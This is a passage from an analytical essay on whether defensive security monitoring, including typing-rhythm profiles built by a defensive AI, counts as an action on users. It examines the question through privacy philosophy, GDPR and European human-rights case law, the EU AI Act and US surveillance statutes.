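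The philosopher Kevin Macnish (2018) describes the same change in terms of risk in *Government Surveillance and Why Defining Privacy Matters in a Post-Snowden World*. He uses Jonathan Wolff's distinction between the people who decide to take a risk, those who benefit from it, and those who are harmed if it goes wrong. While a person controls her own information, she fills all three roles. When a "new controller" takes over, that person makes the decisions and may receive the benefits, but she still bears any harm. Wolff compares this arrangement to bankers gambling with other people's money before the 2008 crash.

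Defensive records don't fit that comparison exactly, since users benefit when fewer thieves get into their accounts. They are closer to another of Wolff's cases, a law that makes motorcyclists wear helmets, where the same people bear the burden and get the benefit but someone else decides. But if the service later sells the typing data, the users lose that benefit and keep the risk.

The third premise is the easiest to attack. A shopkeeper who remembers a customer's face changes her position, because the shopkeeper can treat her differently next time, but it would be strange to call remembering her an action on her. A rival who opens a shop next door can also change the shopkeeper's position, by ruining the business, without knowing anything about the shopkeeper. The premise is more plausible if it covers only deliberate records about a particular person that outlast the decision they were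 made for and that someone could use again. The blacklist and the typing profile both fit this description. The European Court of Human Rights similarly treats storing personal information as an interference in itself.

Permission to protect something rarely covers every useful means of protecting it, so the fourth premise can stand even though hardening, in the broad sense, includes detection, and detection sometimes requires records. A guard hired to protect a warehouse can fit stronger locks, but the job alone doesn't entitle the guard to keep a file on everyone who lives in the street, even if the file would help to catch a burglar. Macnish (2014), in *Just Surveillance*, borrows tests from the ethics of war and asks what the reason for surveillance is, whether the watcher has the authority to carry it out, and whether the watcher has declared the intention to do so. A mandate to harden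 a system supplies a reason, but it doesn't establish that the watcher has the authority or has declared the intention.

### When only software looks

The US judge Richard Posner replied to arguments of this kind during the debate over the National Security Agency's surveillance programmes, writing in *Our Domestic Intelligence Crisis* (2005) that "machine collection and processing of data cannot, as such, invade privacy". He reasoned that because a computer is not sentient, having it sift the data first protects privacy by keeping most of the material from human readers. Solove called the argument startling and troublesome on the day it appeared. In a later passage quoted by Young (2006), Posner accepted that legal limits apply once an intelligence officer wants to read a conversation that the computer has picked out.

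Posner has a point about human curiosity. In *Unblinking Eyes*, Macnish (2012) imagines a camera operator who sees his former girlfriend walk into a shop selling lingerie and adult toys. An automated camera would not single her out over a past relationship, but if the system stores the film, someone may watch it later.

Software can also change how an institution treats people before anyone looks at their data. Macnish describes a system for spotting abandoned luggage that infers who is travelling together from how people walk in groups. If its model is based on how Westerners walk, it may fail to recognise other travellers as companions and report a bag left with a friend as a threat. Travellers can explain themselves to a human guard, but usually not to an automated gate. Defensive software can similarly lock a customer's account without any member of staff knowing the customer exists.

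The software Posner described searched for names, addresses and phone numbers, whereas the language-model monitor built by Sumers and colleagues writes a report on what each user has been doing. That report lets a member of staff learn in five minutes what would otherwise take days. This is true even if, as a defender of Posner could say, the model doesn't understand what it summarises, so no privacy is lost until a person reads the report.

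Sentience is an odd test of whether collecting data about a person is already an action on that person. Software that feels nothing can produce a detailed account of someone's life, while a drug-detection dog, which is sentient, reveals only whether a bag smells of drugs.

### Control and access

Posner's claim is about privacy, which philosophers define in different ways. On the *control account*, a person loses privacy when she loses control over her information. On the *access account*, she loses it only when someone sees or hears that information. When an agency collects millions of emails and reads a few hundred, the control account implies a large loss of privacy and the access account a small one.

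Julie Inness, a leading defender of the control account, describes a woman who suspects that someone is listening to her conversation and drags her friend into a closet to escape. Inness thinks the listener has already invaded the woman's privacy by forcing her to hide. Macnish replies that the listener has only threatened her privacy, although a threat can also be wrong.

Macnish defends the access account with a story about a diary left in a café. The owner returns after half an hour and finds it on a stranger's table. There are four possibilities:

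| | The stranger does not attempt blackmail | The stranger attempts blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| She has not read the diary | No loss of privacy or security | Loss of security only |
| She has read the diary | Loss of privacy only | Loss of both |

The owner loses control in all four cases but loses privacy in only two, so Macnish concludes that control and privacy are different things. The blackmailer who hasn't read the diary can still demand £100,000 by pretending to know what it contains, and the owner will probably be worse off than if the blackmailer had read it and kept quiet.

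Macnish concludes that someone who takes control of another person's information exposes them to new risks and can make them feel insecure, even if nobody reads it and their privacy is intact. The second premise of the four-premise argument therefore holds on both accounts. They disagree about whether to call the change a loss of privacy, but the premise concerns the person's position and doesn't mention privacy.

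An action on a person isn't always wrong. In the kindest version of the story, the stranger sees the diary lying on a table, picks it up, keeps it shut and guards it until the owner returns. She has taken control of something private without permission, and Macnish thinks she did the right thing. The operator of a defensive AI could compare it to her, but she held one diary for half an hour because its owner had left it behind, whereas a service that profiles typing seeks out the data and keeps it for as long as the account is open.

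Solove (2026) doubts that a single definition of privacy is worth finding. He treats privacy as a family of related problems with no common core, and warns that narrow definitions restrict how courts and policymakers think about it. On this view, whether an unread profile is a privacy loss matters less than what the service can now do with it.

### Accepted terms and good intentions

Users usually click to accept a service's terms, which may mention security monitoring. Real agreement would defeat the third premise, which covers only changes made without agreement. If a customer reads about a typing check and switches it on to protect her savings, the service isn't acting on her in the relevant sense. But the permission then comes from her decision, so a hardening mandate alone still isn't enough.

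Most acceptance of privacy terms is poorly informed. In *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, Nissenbaum (2011) argues that notice and consent wrongly assumes people can understand all the relevant facts when they accept. Better-written policies can't fix this, because a customer would need to know what typing data reveals, who might buy the company, and which methods of analysis someone will invent next year. The terms also can't bind visitors who are fingerprinted before seeing them.

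In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, Helen Nissenbaum (2004) argues that information should be gathered and shared only in ways that fit the norms of the setting it came from. A patient who describes her symptoms to a doctor expects the doctor to share them with a specialist, but not with her employer. On this view, using typing rhythm to check a login might be acceptable, but using the same records to rank staff by speed would not be.

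*The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, a critical study, describes the theory as perhaps the dominant account of privacy among policy-oriented scholars in law and computer science. The theory gives less guidance on new kinds of data. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) discusses how raw data, such as bare GPS coordinates, can escape the norms because it appears to have no meaning. Typing data poses the same problem. A reader learns nothing from the fact that someone held down the "t" key for 90 milliseconds, and few people have any settled expectation about who should know it, but thousands of such timings can identify the typist.

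Intentions matter when judging whether someone has done wrong, but they are less useful for deciding whether someone has acted on another person. A service may therefore be acting on account holders even if it aims only to protect their accounts and has no interest in them. Macnish illustrates this in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Surveillance Ethics* with a landlord who puts a camera in a tenant's bathroom in case a burglar climbs through the window. The landlord may care only about the burglar, but still ends up spying on the tenant.

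A better version of this reply relies on the difference between a means and a side effect. When police tap a suspect's phone, they also hear the suspect's family. In *The Relative Moral Risks of Untargeted and Targeted Surveillance*, the philosopher Katerina Hadjimatheou accepts that the tap harms the relatives but denies that it treats them as suspects. The police don't need the relatives' conversations. A packet filter is similar, because a private message may pass through it without playing any part in the defence. A typing check is different, because it compares each login with the customer's own past behaviour. It can't work without data about innocent people, so the service can't call recording them a side effect.

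### Power that nobody uses

Collecting data about a customer can be an action on her even if the service never leaks or misuses the profile and she never learns that it exists. Calo (2011), in *The Boundaries of Privacy Harm*, separates privacy violations from privacy harms and argues that each can occur without the other. Similarly, an action on a person need not harm her. A burglar who enters a house, looks around and leaves everything in place has done something to the owner, even if the owner never suffers for it.

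Republican political philosophy, an old tradition of thought about self-government unrelated to the US party, goes further. It defines freedom as the absence of *domination*. You are dominated when someone else has a power they could use against you without an effective check. A slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could stop being kind at any time. *A republican account of the value of privacy* (Roberts, 2015) applies this idea to people who have lost privacy, whether they suffer interference as a result, know about the loss but suffer no interference, or neither know nor suffer interference. Liberal accounts based on interference or anxiety have more trouble with the last case, which is also that of the customer with the unopened profile.

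This account can seem to imply that anyone with the power to hurt others dominates them, which would absurdly include every neighbour who owns a kitchen knife. The usual reply is that laws and police keep the neighbour's power in check. How far a typing profile subjects a customer to domination therefore depends on details such as who can open it, whether the service logs each access, when it deletes the data, and whether the customer could realistically move elsewhere. Clarke, in *Dataveillance*, considers the relationship between large data-holding organisations and the public badly unbalanced, and *Surveillance, freedom and the republic* argues that surveillance power has outgrown the institutions that republicans traditionally relied on to restrain it.

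The republican account supports the second premise particularly well, since a record can give its keeper power even if the keeper never uses it. It also suggests that the action becomes wrong when nobody can stop the keeper from misusing that power. Good checks could make the record acceptable, but collecting the data would still be an action on the person.

### Watching everyone lightly or a few people closely

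Hadjimatheou argues that watching only suspects, which a defender might prefer because it affects fewer people, is often worse for the people watched. Pulling one passenger out of an airport queue marks that passenger as suspicious in front of everyone else, unlike sending every passenger through a metal detector. The more closely surveillance targets individuals, the fewer people it affects, but the more it stigmatises and intrudes on each of them. Profiling falls between targeted and universal surveillance, and it carries the highest risk of discrimination because it relies on generalisations about what suspicious people are like.

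Hadjimatheou finds untargeted surveillance easiest to justify when it enforces the rules of one institution or activity, and an online service fits that description fairly well. It also deters people better than targeted surveillance, since anyone planning to break the rules knows they will be checked.

Comparing online defences to a metal detector makes many of them seem less intrusive than they are. Passengers can see a metal detector, know in advance that it will be there, and can leave private things out of their bags. It also doesn't need to keep a record of them. Device fingerprinting is usually invisible, so it is harder for users to object to and can't deter an attacker who doesn't know about it. A typing profile covers everyone equally, as a metal detector does, but it holds far more information about each person and lasts much longer.

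Street cameras are a closer match. Hadjimatheou divides their use into two stages: the camera records everybody who passes, which burdens each of them very little, and the police later watch only the footage that may show a particular crime. A defensive AI follows the same two stages when it profiles all users and then investigates those it flags. But the police start from a known incident, while a detector that scans for unusual behaviour often has none, and nearly everyone it flags will be innocent.

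British police had similarly poor results under a counter-terrorism law that let them stop and search people on a hunch. According to a campaign group's figures that Hadjimatheou cites, as few as 0.6 per cent of those searches led to an arrest in 2008/9. Hadjimatheou objects to the policy because it singled people out without any objective ground for suspicion. A detector's flag at least rests on evidence, but at Magnet's error rates only about 0.2 per cent of the flags on the service would be correct. Such a flag might justify an extra login step, but probably not treating the customer as a suspect.

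### Whether innocent people can be liable to being watched

In ethics, a person is *liable* to some treatment if something about them or their conduct means that the treatment does not wrong them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a suspect who has given the police reasonable grounds to tap a phone. The 100 attackers on the service are liable to some monitoring for a similar reason, but the other 999,900 users have only opened an account.

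A person's membership of a group rarely justifies watching them. Macnish imagines a city where 1,999 of the 2,000 teenagers shoplift and nobody else does, so watching all the teenagers burdens only one innocent person. He would allow group profiling only if a significant majority of the group deserved it, the benefits outweighed the wrongs, and the surveillance worked. On the service, though, innocent users outnumber attackers by about 10,000 to one.

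There may still be good reasons to watch people who are not liable. The total benefit may be large and the burden on each person small. Another reason is fairness, and Hadjimatheou discusses a principle of reciprocity, under which people who benefit from a shared activity should also share its burdens. A customer who wants protection from account thieves has little reason to object when the service counts her own failed logins.

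Whether the justification is liability or one of these other reasons affects what the service owes people afterwards. A burglar has little ground to complain about a camera that filmed the break-in, but an innocent customer who carries a burden for everyone's benefit has a much stronger claim to know about it, to have it kept as small as possible, and to get quick help when the system makes a mistake.

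### Six cases

The table applies the four accounts of privacy and power to six practices. The entries are inferences from the theories, whose defenders mostly developed them with other examples in mind.

| Case | Access | Control | Contextual integrity | Republican |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A firewall drops a malformed packet | No loss | No real loss | Acceptable | No lasting power |
| A filter moves spam to a junk folder | No loss unless staff read the mail | Small loss | Acceptable unless the provider reuses the text | Some power over which messages arrive |
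| A dog sniffs a traveller's bag | Loss if the dog reacts | Small loss | Depends on the place | Depends on the handler's freedom to choose whom to check |
| A service counts failed logins for an hour | No loss | Very small loss | Acceptable | Little power |
| A service stores a typing profile | No loss until someone opens it | Clear loss | Depends on its use | Lasting power unless others can check it |
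| An investigator compiles a named dossier | Clear loss | Clear loss | Depends on who receives it | Great power unless others can check it |

The firewall acts on a packet and keeps nothing about its sender. The spam filter is a harder case, because it examines private messages and may hide one that matters. If it classifies each message separately and the recipient can look in the junk folder, it acts mainly on messages. But many filters also keep a reputation score for each sender. These filters have started to act on people, because an innocent person can be left with a low score for months.

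A police sniffer dog keeps no record, but its reaction can lead within seconds to a search, which is plainly an action on the traveller. The sniff is also an action, though a much slighter one. Where the police take the dog also matters. Hadjimatheou notes that sending dogs only into "problem" schools resembles profiling, even if they sniff every pupil there.

The login counter is a test of whether the argument goes too far. Almost everyone regards it as ordinary hardening, and a mandate that excluded it would be nearly useless. Under the narrower version of the third premise, a tally kept for an hour doesn't count as an action on the user, because it is used for one decision and then deleted. Keeping every failed login for five years would count, because the service would then have a record of when each customer was awake, travelling or forgetful. The Australian Privacy Foundation, drawing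 on Clarke's work, similarly demands that mass surveillance be "intentionally forgetful", destroying data as soon as it turns out not to serve its specific purpose.

The typing profile is different because it describes a particular person, lasts for years, and could serve purposes unrelated to security, such as monitoring employees or recognising the same person on another site. Of the four accounts, only the access account holds that a profile nobody opens involves no loss, and Macnish, who defends that account, still thinks that taking control of people's information can harm them. An AI therefore needs more than an instruction to harden the service before it builds such profiles.

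A named dossier is the clearest action on a person, but it may be easier to justify than the typing profiles. An attacker is liable to investigation if investigators have good evidence against them, while the typing profiles would describe 999,900 people who are not liable to investigation.

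## What does European law let a defender collect?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies as soon as a company collects information about a person, even if no human ever sees it. The regulation doesn't forbid defensive monitoring, but the company needs a legal basis for it, which is harder to establish when the data is more intrusive. If a defensive AI collects the data, the company that runs it is responsible, because only a person or an organisation can be a *controller*, the party that decides why and how to use the data.

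### When a record is personal data

Article 4(1) of the GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Courts interpret the regulation with the help of its explanatory notes, called recitals. Under recital 26, people are identifiable if the company or someone else could realistically single them out. Recital 30 mentions network addresses and cookie identifiers as traces that can be used to do this.

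In *Breyer* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice applied similar wording in an older law to security logs. Patrick Breyer objected to German federal websites storing visitors' network addresses to protect against attacks. The addresses changed from one connection to the next, and only the internet provider knew who had used which. The Court held that they were still personal data if the website operator had a legal way to get the visitor's name, for example through the authorities after a cyberattack. So if an operator can legally trace an attacker, every visitor's address can be personal data.

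In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), an EU agency that handles failing banks had sent the consultancy Deloitte comments from shareholders and creditors, labelled with codes instead of names. The Court held that such pseudonymous data isn't automatically personal for everyone who receives it, because the recipient may have no realistic way to identify anyone. But the agency held the key to the codes, so it still had to tell the commenters that it would share their comments.

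On the service with one million accounts, an account's count of failed logins is personal data because the service can match the account number to an email address or a bank card. If the service sends typing records to an outside security firm under random labels, the records might not be personal data for that firm, but only if the firm cannot identify people from the records themselves. That is harder to guarantee for a year of messages than for a list of login times.

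### Interest, necessity and balance

A company can process personal data only on one of the six legal bases in Article 6 of the GDPR. Consent works badly for catching attackers, because they can refuse it. Most defenders rely instead on *legitimate interests*, under Article 6(1)(f). This basis has three conditions, according to *One-stop-shop Case Digest* (McIntyre, 2025), a review written for the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators. The company must pursue a legitimate interest, it must need the data for that purpose, and the rights and interests of the people concerned must not outweigh the company's interest.

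Defenders usually meet the first condition easily. Fraud prevention is a legitimate interest under recital 47, and so is network security under recital 49, including keeping out intruders and stopping denial-of-service attacks. Both recitals cover only data that is strictly necessary.

But the interest must belong to the company or a third party, and users don't count as third parties when the data is their own. The Bavarian regulator relied on this rule in a case about Worldcoin, which scans people's irises to give each person a single online identity. It reasoned that a company acting only in its users' interests could otherwise make decisions about their data without asking them. The service should therefore justify a typing check by its own interest in preventing account theft.

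A commercial company also can't normally collect data to help the police with crimes unrelated to its business. It can investigate an attack on itself, but a general register of suspicious people would be much harder to justify. Article 10 adds restrictions on data about criminal offences, which could affect companies' shared blacklists of named fraudsters.

The Court of Justice has held that data meets the necessity condition only if the company couldn't reasonably achieve its aim just as effectively by less intrusive means. The company therefore needs evidence of whether its defence works and how well the alternatives work.

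A typing check can't catch attackers who opened their own accounts, so the service couldn't call a million typing templates necessary for stopping them. If the 100 attackers are using stolen passwords instead, the check might catch many of them, but the service would have to explain why passkeys wouldn't work as well. If passkeys would stop 95 of the 100 and the typing check would catch four of the remaining five, the service would have to justify the million templates by those four attackers alone.

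The words "just as effectively" mean that a much weaker alternative doesn't make the stronger measure unnecessary. Necessity also limits how much data the service can collect and how long it can keep it, which would probably rule out a five-year record of failed logins.

False alarms matter mostly in the balancing test. At its equal error rate, the typing check would flag about 33,300 genuine users. The service's interest might still prevail if it asked those users for one more login step, but probably not if it locked them out for a week.

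The balance also depends on what users can reasonably expect. McIntyre describes an antivirus company that gave a sister company pseudonymous data on about 100 million users, including their browsing histories, for analysis and sale. The Czech regulator found that people who install antivirus software to protect their privacy could not have expected this. A security purpose can therefore justify collecting data without justifying later uses of it.

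### How regulators have decided security and fraud cases

McIntyre reviewed 62 decisions by national regulators under the EU's procedure for cross-border cases and five binding decisions by the Board, and found that regulators gave companies considerable latitude to fight fraud. The companies that lost had usually overlooked a simpler way to get the same result.

| What the company did | Regulator | Result | Main reason |
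|---|---|---|---|
| Sent details of invoice orders to a fraud-checking firm | Sweden | Allowed | The seller lacked the expertise to assess the risk itself |
| Kept scrambled card details or email addresses to stop repeat free trials | Sweden, Romania | Allowed | It needed them to recognise returning customers |
| Scanned visitors' computers for remote-control software | Brandenburg | Allowed | The regulator considered the scan proportionate |
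| Used photographs of hotel guests to prevent fraud | Spain | Rejected | Staff could check surnames and room numbers, or ask for signatures |
| Required a phone number, partly to query suspected fraud | Berlin | Rejected | It could email customers and block suspect payments |
| Planned to keep iris codes after users closed their accounts | Bavaria | Rejected | It could ask connected services whether they had banned the user |
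| Secretly hid the posts of suspected rule-breakers | Lithuania | Rejected | It had less intrusive options, and users could not expect it |

The free-trial cases show how a service can recognise a returning customer while storing less about them. A cryptographic function turns a card number into a string of characters. The same card always produces the same string, so the service can compare strings without keeping the card number in readable form.

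Worldcoin wanted to keep iris codes so that a banned user couldn't delete their data and register again. The Bavarian regulator accepted that online services may need permanent bans, but objected that Worldcoin's plan placed every user "under general suspicion". By the same reasoning, the service with one million accounts could probably keep a label for each attacker it has banned. It would find it much harder to justify keeping biometric records of the other 999,900 users in case it later needed to ban one of them.

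The regulator also recognised that people have an interest in being able to lie about their identity, for example to a shop that insists on a phone number it doesn't need. An iris scan removes that option. It can also reject a genuine user, who could lose access to essential services if many of those services relied on the same scan.

The Lithuanian case matters for defenders who prefer not to tell suspects they have been detected. A court upheld the regulator's decision, reasoning that users who don't know about a restriction can't challenge it. The EU's Digital Services Act now requires online platforms to give users reasons for such restrictions.

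The Brandenburg decision is the most permissive toward defenders, but also the least convincing. The auction site claimed to scan only high-risk visitors but scanned everyone. The regulator approved the scans even though it found that ordinary users wouldn't expect them. It also never considered whether the site needed consent to examine their computers, a separate requirement under EU law.

Many banks think regulators are too strict. In 2024 the European Data Protection Board published draft guidelines that told companies to name the type of fraud they want to prevent and the data they need for it. Under the draft, the customer's interests would probably prevail if the fraud was not of substantial importance. In its *EBF response to the European Data Protection Board's consultation* (2024), the European Banking Federation objects that almost any fraud is important, that criminals keep changing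 their methods, and that detailed public explanations would show them how to avoid detection. It also warns that having to rule out every less intrusive method could hold back innovation.

The point about detailed explanations is fair, but a bank can tell customers that it analyses their typing without publishing the threshold. Payment law already requires banks to take measures against fraud, so they can often rely on a legal obligation instead of legitimate interests, which puts them in a stronger legal position than most companies. The federation gives no estimate of how much fraud its members would miss under the guidelines, and the decisions McIntyre reviewed don't suggest that regulators routinely block fraud detection.

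### When typing rhythm is biometric data

Article 4(14) of the GDPR defines biometric data as personal data that results from technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics and allows or confirms that person's unique identification. Typing rhythm is a behavioural characteristic, but whether a recording of it is biometric data depends on what the service does with the recording.

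The timing of a user's keystrokes is probably biometric data if the service compares it with a stored template at each login to check that the account's owner is typing. But it probably isn't if the service uses it only to tell people from bots, because the service isn't then trying to establish who anyone is.

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits using biometric data to uniquely identify a person unless an exception applies, and legitimate interests are not among the exceptions. A private service would usually need the user's explicit consent or a specific law that permits this use. Consent must be freely given, so the service should offer another secure way to log in.

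Some lawyers argue that Article 9 covers *identification*, in which software searches many records to find out who someone is, but not *verification*, in which it compares one person with one template. The Board treats both as covered. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft amendment to the GDPR, does too, since it proposes a new exception for verification.

A service could also argue that typing is too unreliable to identify anyone uniquely. The benchmark results give this argument some support, but the less accurate the service says its typing check is, the harder it is to show that the check is necessary.

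### Reading information from a user's device

A second EU law, the ePrivacy Directive, protects the user's device. Under Article 5(3), a company needs consent to store information on the device or access information already there. The rule applies even if the information isn't personal data, and a legitimate interest can't replace consent.

The Board's guidelines 2/2023 interpret "access" broadly. They count most device fingerprinting as access, because a script on the web page makes the browser send back details of the device. The same reasoning probably covers a script that records keystroke timing and sends it to the service.

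Companies don't need consent for access that is strictly necessary to provide an online service the user has explicitly asked for. In 2012 the Board's predecessor said this exemption covers cookies that detect repeated failed logins, because they protect the service the user is trying to reach. The exemption doesn't cover cookies that protect other websites or services the user hasn't requested.

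A login counter therefore fits the exemption well. Fingerprinting a customer's device at login may fit too, if the service uses the result only to protect that login. Fingerprinting everyone who reads the home page is much harder to justify, and so is adding the fingerprints to a database that many companies share.

Regulators have not applied the rule consistently. As McIntyre reports, the French regulator found that a scooter-rental company broke the rule by using reCaptcha, Google's tool for telling people from bots, without users' consent. In Sweden, the telecommunications regulator enforces the device rule and the privacy regulator enforces the GDPR, so neither examines the whole practice. That division helps explain how the German auction site could scan its visitors' computers without anyone ruling on consent.

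### Decisions made by software

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Closing the account of someone who earns a living through the service would probably have such an effect, but asking for an extra login step would not. The Estonian regulator held that Article 22 did not apply to rental scooters that weighed their riders to detect two people sharing one, because the company only sent the rider a warning.

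Automated decisions with serious effects are lawful if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. If the decision rests on a contract or consent, the person must be able to contest it and have a human review it. If the decision relies on biometric data that Article 9 protects, the company needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

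A company can't avoid these rules by having another firm do the scoring. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), a German credit agency argued that it only calculated scores and that the banks decided whether to lend. The Court of Justice held that calculating a score was itself an automated decision if the banks relied heavily on that score. The same reasoning could apply to a security vendor whose customers close accounts almost automatically because of its fraud score.

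Human review takes a lot of staff time when most flags are wrong. At Magnet's test rates, the service would flag nearly 36,000 accounts. If staff spent five minutes on each, the reviews would take about 3,000 hours. Approving every flag without checking it would be faster, but the decisions would still be automated in substance.

The EU's AI Act bans AI systems from predicting, based solely on profiling or personality traits, whether someone will commit a crime. The ban doesn't cover systems that help a human assess someone's involvement in a crime based on objective, verifiable facts. Such facts would include ten thousand fake clicks from one account, but not a customer's age, neighbourhood or typing style.

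The Act also bans building face databases by scraping images indiscriminately from the internet, which rules out one way of identifying unknown attackers. Employers may not use AI to infer staff emotions from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons, so a company probably can't look for disloyal employees by analysing their typing for signs of stress. The Act does not ban checking that a user is who they claim to be, and it leaves such checks out of its list of high-risk biometric systems.

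### Storage as an interference

The European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU body, has ruled more directly on whether storing data affects a person. In *S. and Marper v United Kingdom* (2008), the police had kept the fingerprints and DNA of two people they had arrested, one of whom was later acquitted and the other had his case dropped. The judges held that storing data about someone's private life interferes with the right to respect for it, whatever anyone does with the data later. They found that the UK had violated this right by keeping unconvicted people's data indefinitely, however minor the suspected offence.

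*Big Brother Watch v United Kingdom* (2021) concerned British intelligence's bulk interception of communications. The Court described four stages: collecting the communications, searching them automatically, having analysts read some of them, and keeping and using the results. It held that the interference grows more serious at each stage, and that collecting communications and discarding them at once is not a particularly serious interference. The Court found that the British system lacked adequate safeguards, partly because no body independent of the government had authorised the interception, but it didn't forbid bulk interception itself.

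These judgments support the view that collecting data about a person is itself an action on that person. They also suggest that a packet filter interferes much less than a staff report on one user's activity. But the European Convention on Human Rights binds states, so the judgments apply directly to a police database and only indirectly to a company's typing templates.

### Changes in the EU and the UK

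In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would amend both the GDPR and the ePrivacy Directive. The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its position on 21 October 2026. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, and that the European Parliament expects to settle its position in February. The Parliament and the Council must then negotiate a final text, so the existing rules still apply. *Provisional agreement on ‘digital omnibus’ gets green light* (Agence Europe, 2026) reports that negotiators reached a provisional deal in May on a separate package of AI rules, also known as the digital omnibus.

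The Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data so that information would not count as personal for a company with no realistic means of identifying anyone. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, warns in *Data Omnibus Analysis Council Compromise text* (2026) that companies handling the same data could then reach different conclusions about whether the law applies. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the Council decided to keep the existing definition.

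The Council would let companies read information from a device without consent if they need it to keep the user's device secure. This exemption is narrower than it sounds, because protecting a customer's laptop is different from fingerprinting it to protect the service. The Council's draft of May 2026 was narrower still. It explained the exemption as covering only security updates that leave the software's functions unchanged, and users had to get advance notice and be able to switch off automatic installation. The software industry group BSA has called for broader exemptions, including an end to consent requirements for low-risk uses such as fraud detection.

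The May draft would also allow biometric verification without explicit consent if the user has sole control of the biometric data or of the means needed to use it. The Council's examples are data that stays on the user's device and data that the company stores encrypted with a key that only the user holds. A fingerprint that unlocks a passkey could meet this condition, but a typing template that the service can read on its own server could not.

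After leaving the EU, the UK kept its own version of the GDPR, which the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 makes more favourable to defenders. The Act creates a list of "recognised legitimate interests", which includes preventing and detecting crime. A company that uses data for a listed interest no longer has to balance that interest against the user's, but it still has to show that it needs the data. Network security in general is not on the list, so a company that uses data for that purpose on the basis of legitimate interest must still do the balancing test.

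Under the Act, reading a device to prevent or detect fraud also counts as strictly necessary, so it needs no consent, if the fraud is connected with a service the user has requested. A British shop can therefore fingerprint a customer's device at the checkout with much less legal risk than a French one. The Act relaxes the rules on automated decisions too, but not for companies that rely on the new crime-prevention basis, and it keeps tight limits on decisions that use sensitive data such as biometric identifiers.

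### How the law treats each rung

The table applies current EU law to the five kinds of data. The entries are likely outcomes, since regulators judge each case on its facts.

| Rung | Example | Likely legal basis | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Facts about the system | Patching the username flaw | None needed | The GDPR applies if the test data or crash reports contain personal data |
| 2. One event, no history | Dropping a malformed packet | Legitimate interests | The service should discard the data at once |
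| 3. Events linked to one unnamed user | Counting failed logins | Legitimate interests | Short storage; fingerprinting devices beyond the requested service probably needs consent |
| 4. A behavioural profile | Checking typing against a template | Explicit consent, or a specific law | Article 9 probably applies; users need another way to log in and human review of serious decisions |
| 5. A named person | Checking a passport | A legal obligation for banks; otherwise often legitimate interests | The service must show that it needs a name; a face scan usually requires explicit consent |

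## What does US law let a defender collect?

US law lets private defenders collect more data about users than European law does. An American company can usually collect such data unless a specific law forbids it, and no general federal rule requires it, as the EU's necessity test does, to use a less intrusive method when one would work as well. The strictest limits come from state laws on biometric data and from the Constitution when the government takes part in the monitoring.

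### Reading messages to protect a service

The main federal statute is the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986. The Congressional Research Service's overview *Privacy* (2012) describes its three parts. One bans the interception of communications, one protects stored communications, and one restricts devices that record who contacted whom. Illegal interception can bring up to five years in prison. Victims can also claim damages of at least $10,000 each, or $10 billion for one million accounts. Most federal courts hold that a judge may decline to award these damages.

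The interception ban covers only the *content* of a communication, that is, its substance or meaning. A count of failed logins has no such content, and a record of how long someone held down the "t" key probably doesn't either. The ban therefore matters most for defences that read what users write, such as monitors that look for an attack spread over many conversations.

Those defences can rely on several exceptions. Federal law allows interception if one party to the communication consents. A service can ask for consent in its privacy policy, but *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025), a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, notes that people often question whether this is legally sufficient. An AI provider could also argue that it is a party to the communication when a customer writes to its chatbot. Some states, including California, require consent from everyone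 in the conversation, so a national service has good reason to ask all its users.

Another exception covers monitoring in the ordinary course of business. Courts applying it to employers who listen in on calls look for a legitimate business reason and a routine practice, and some also require the employer to notify staff.

The exception that fits security best lets a provider intercept communications when this is a necessary part of running the service or protecting the provider's rights or property. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Exceptions to the Prohibitions*, an archived manual for prosecutors, telephone companies used it to catch callers who cheated the billing system with "blue boxes". One court applied it to an airline that ran a computerised reservation system. The manual says providers may not intercept for other purposes. A service that scans messages to keep thieves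 out of its accounts has a strong claim to the exception. Its claim is weaker if it scans them to protect a stranger whom a customer plans to defraud, because the stranger's savings are not the provider's property.

Once messages are in storage, the law mostly restricts whom the provider can give them to, and leaves the provider free to look at them itself. Under the relevant section, reproduced by the legal publisher FindLaw, a provider can disclose contents with consent, to protect its own rights or property, or to the government in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury. The provider can give records without content, such as login histories, to anyone except a government body without asking the user. A data broker could therefore buy these records legally under this section and offer them to an agency that would have needed a court order or an exception to get them from the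 provider.

### A monitoring law that keeps expiring

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives defenders broader permission. One section, the U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats*, lets a private company monitor its own systems for cybersecurity purposes "notwithstanding any other provision of law", and another company's systems with written consent. Another section, *Protection from liability*, requires courts to promptly dismiss any lawsuit over monitoring that complies with the Act.

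The permission covers only cybersecurity purposes, which the Act defines as protecting an information system, or the information on it, from a threat or a vulnerability. Searching conversations for bomb recipes falls outside that definition. The definition of a threat also excludes conduct that only violates a consumer service's terms. The Act separately authorises "defensive measures", but not those that break into or substantially harm someone else's system, so hacking back remains illegal.

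Congress let the Act lapse at the end of September 2025 and has since revived it only for short periods. DiMolfetta reported in September 2026 that a temporary spending package had moved the expiry date to 11 December (*Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). Banks, utilities and other industries want the protections to last until 2035 (DiMolfetta, November 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has blocked a long renewal. He wants an amendment to stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech (Roll Call, 2026, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*).

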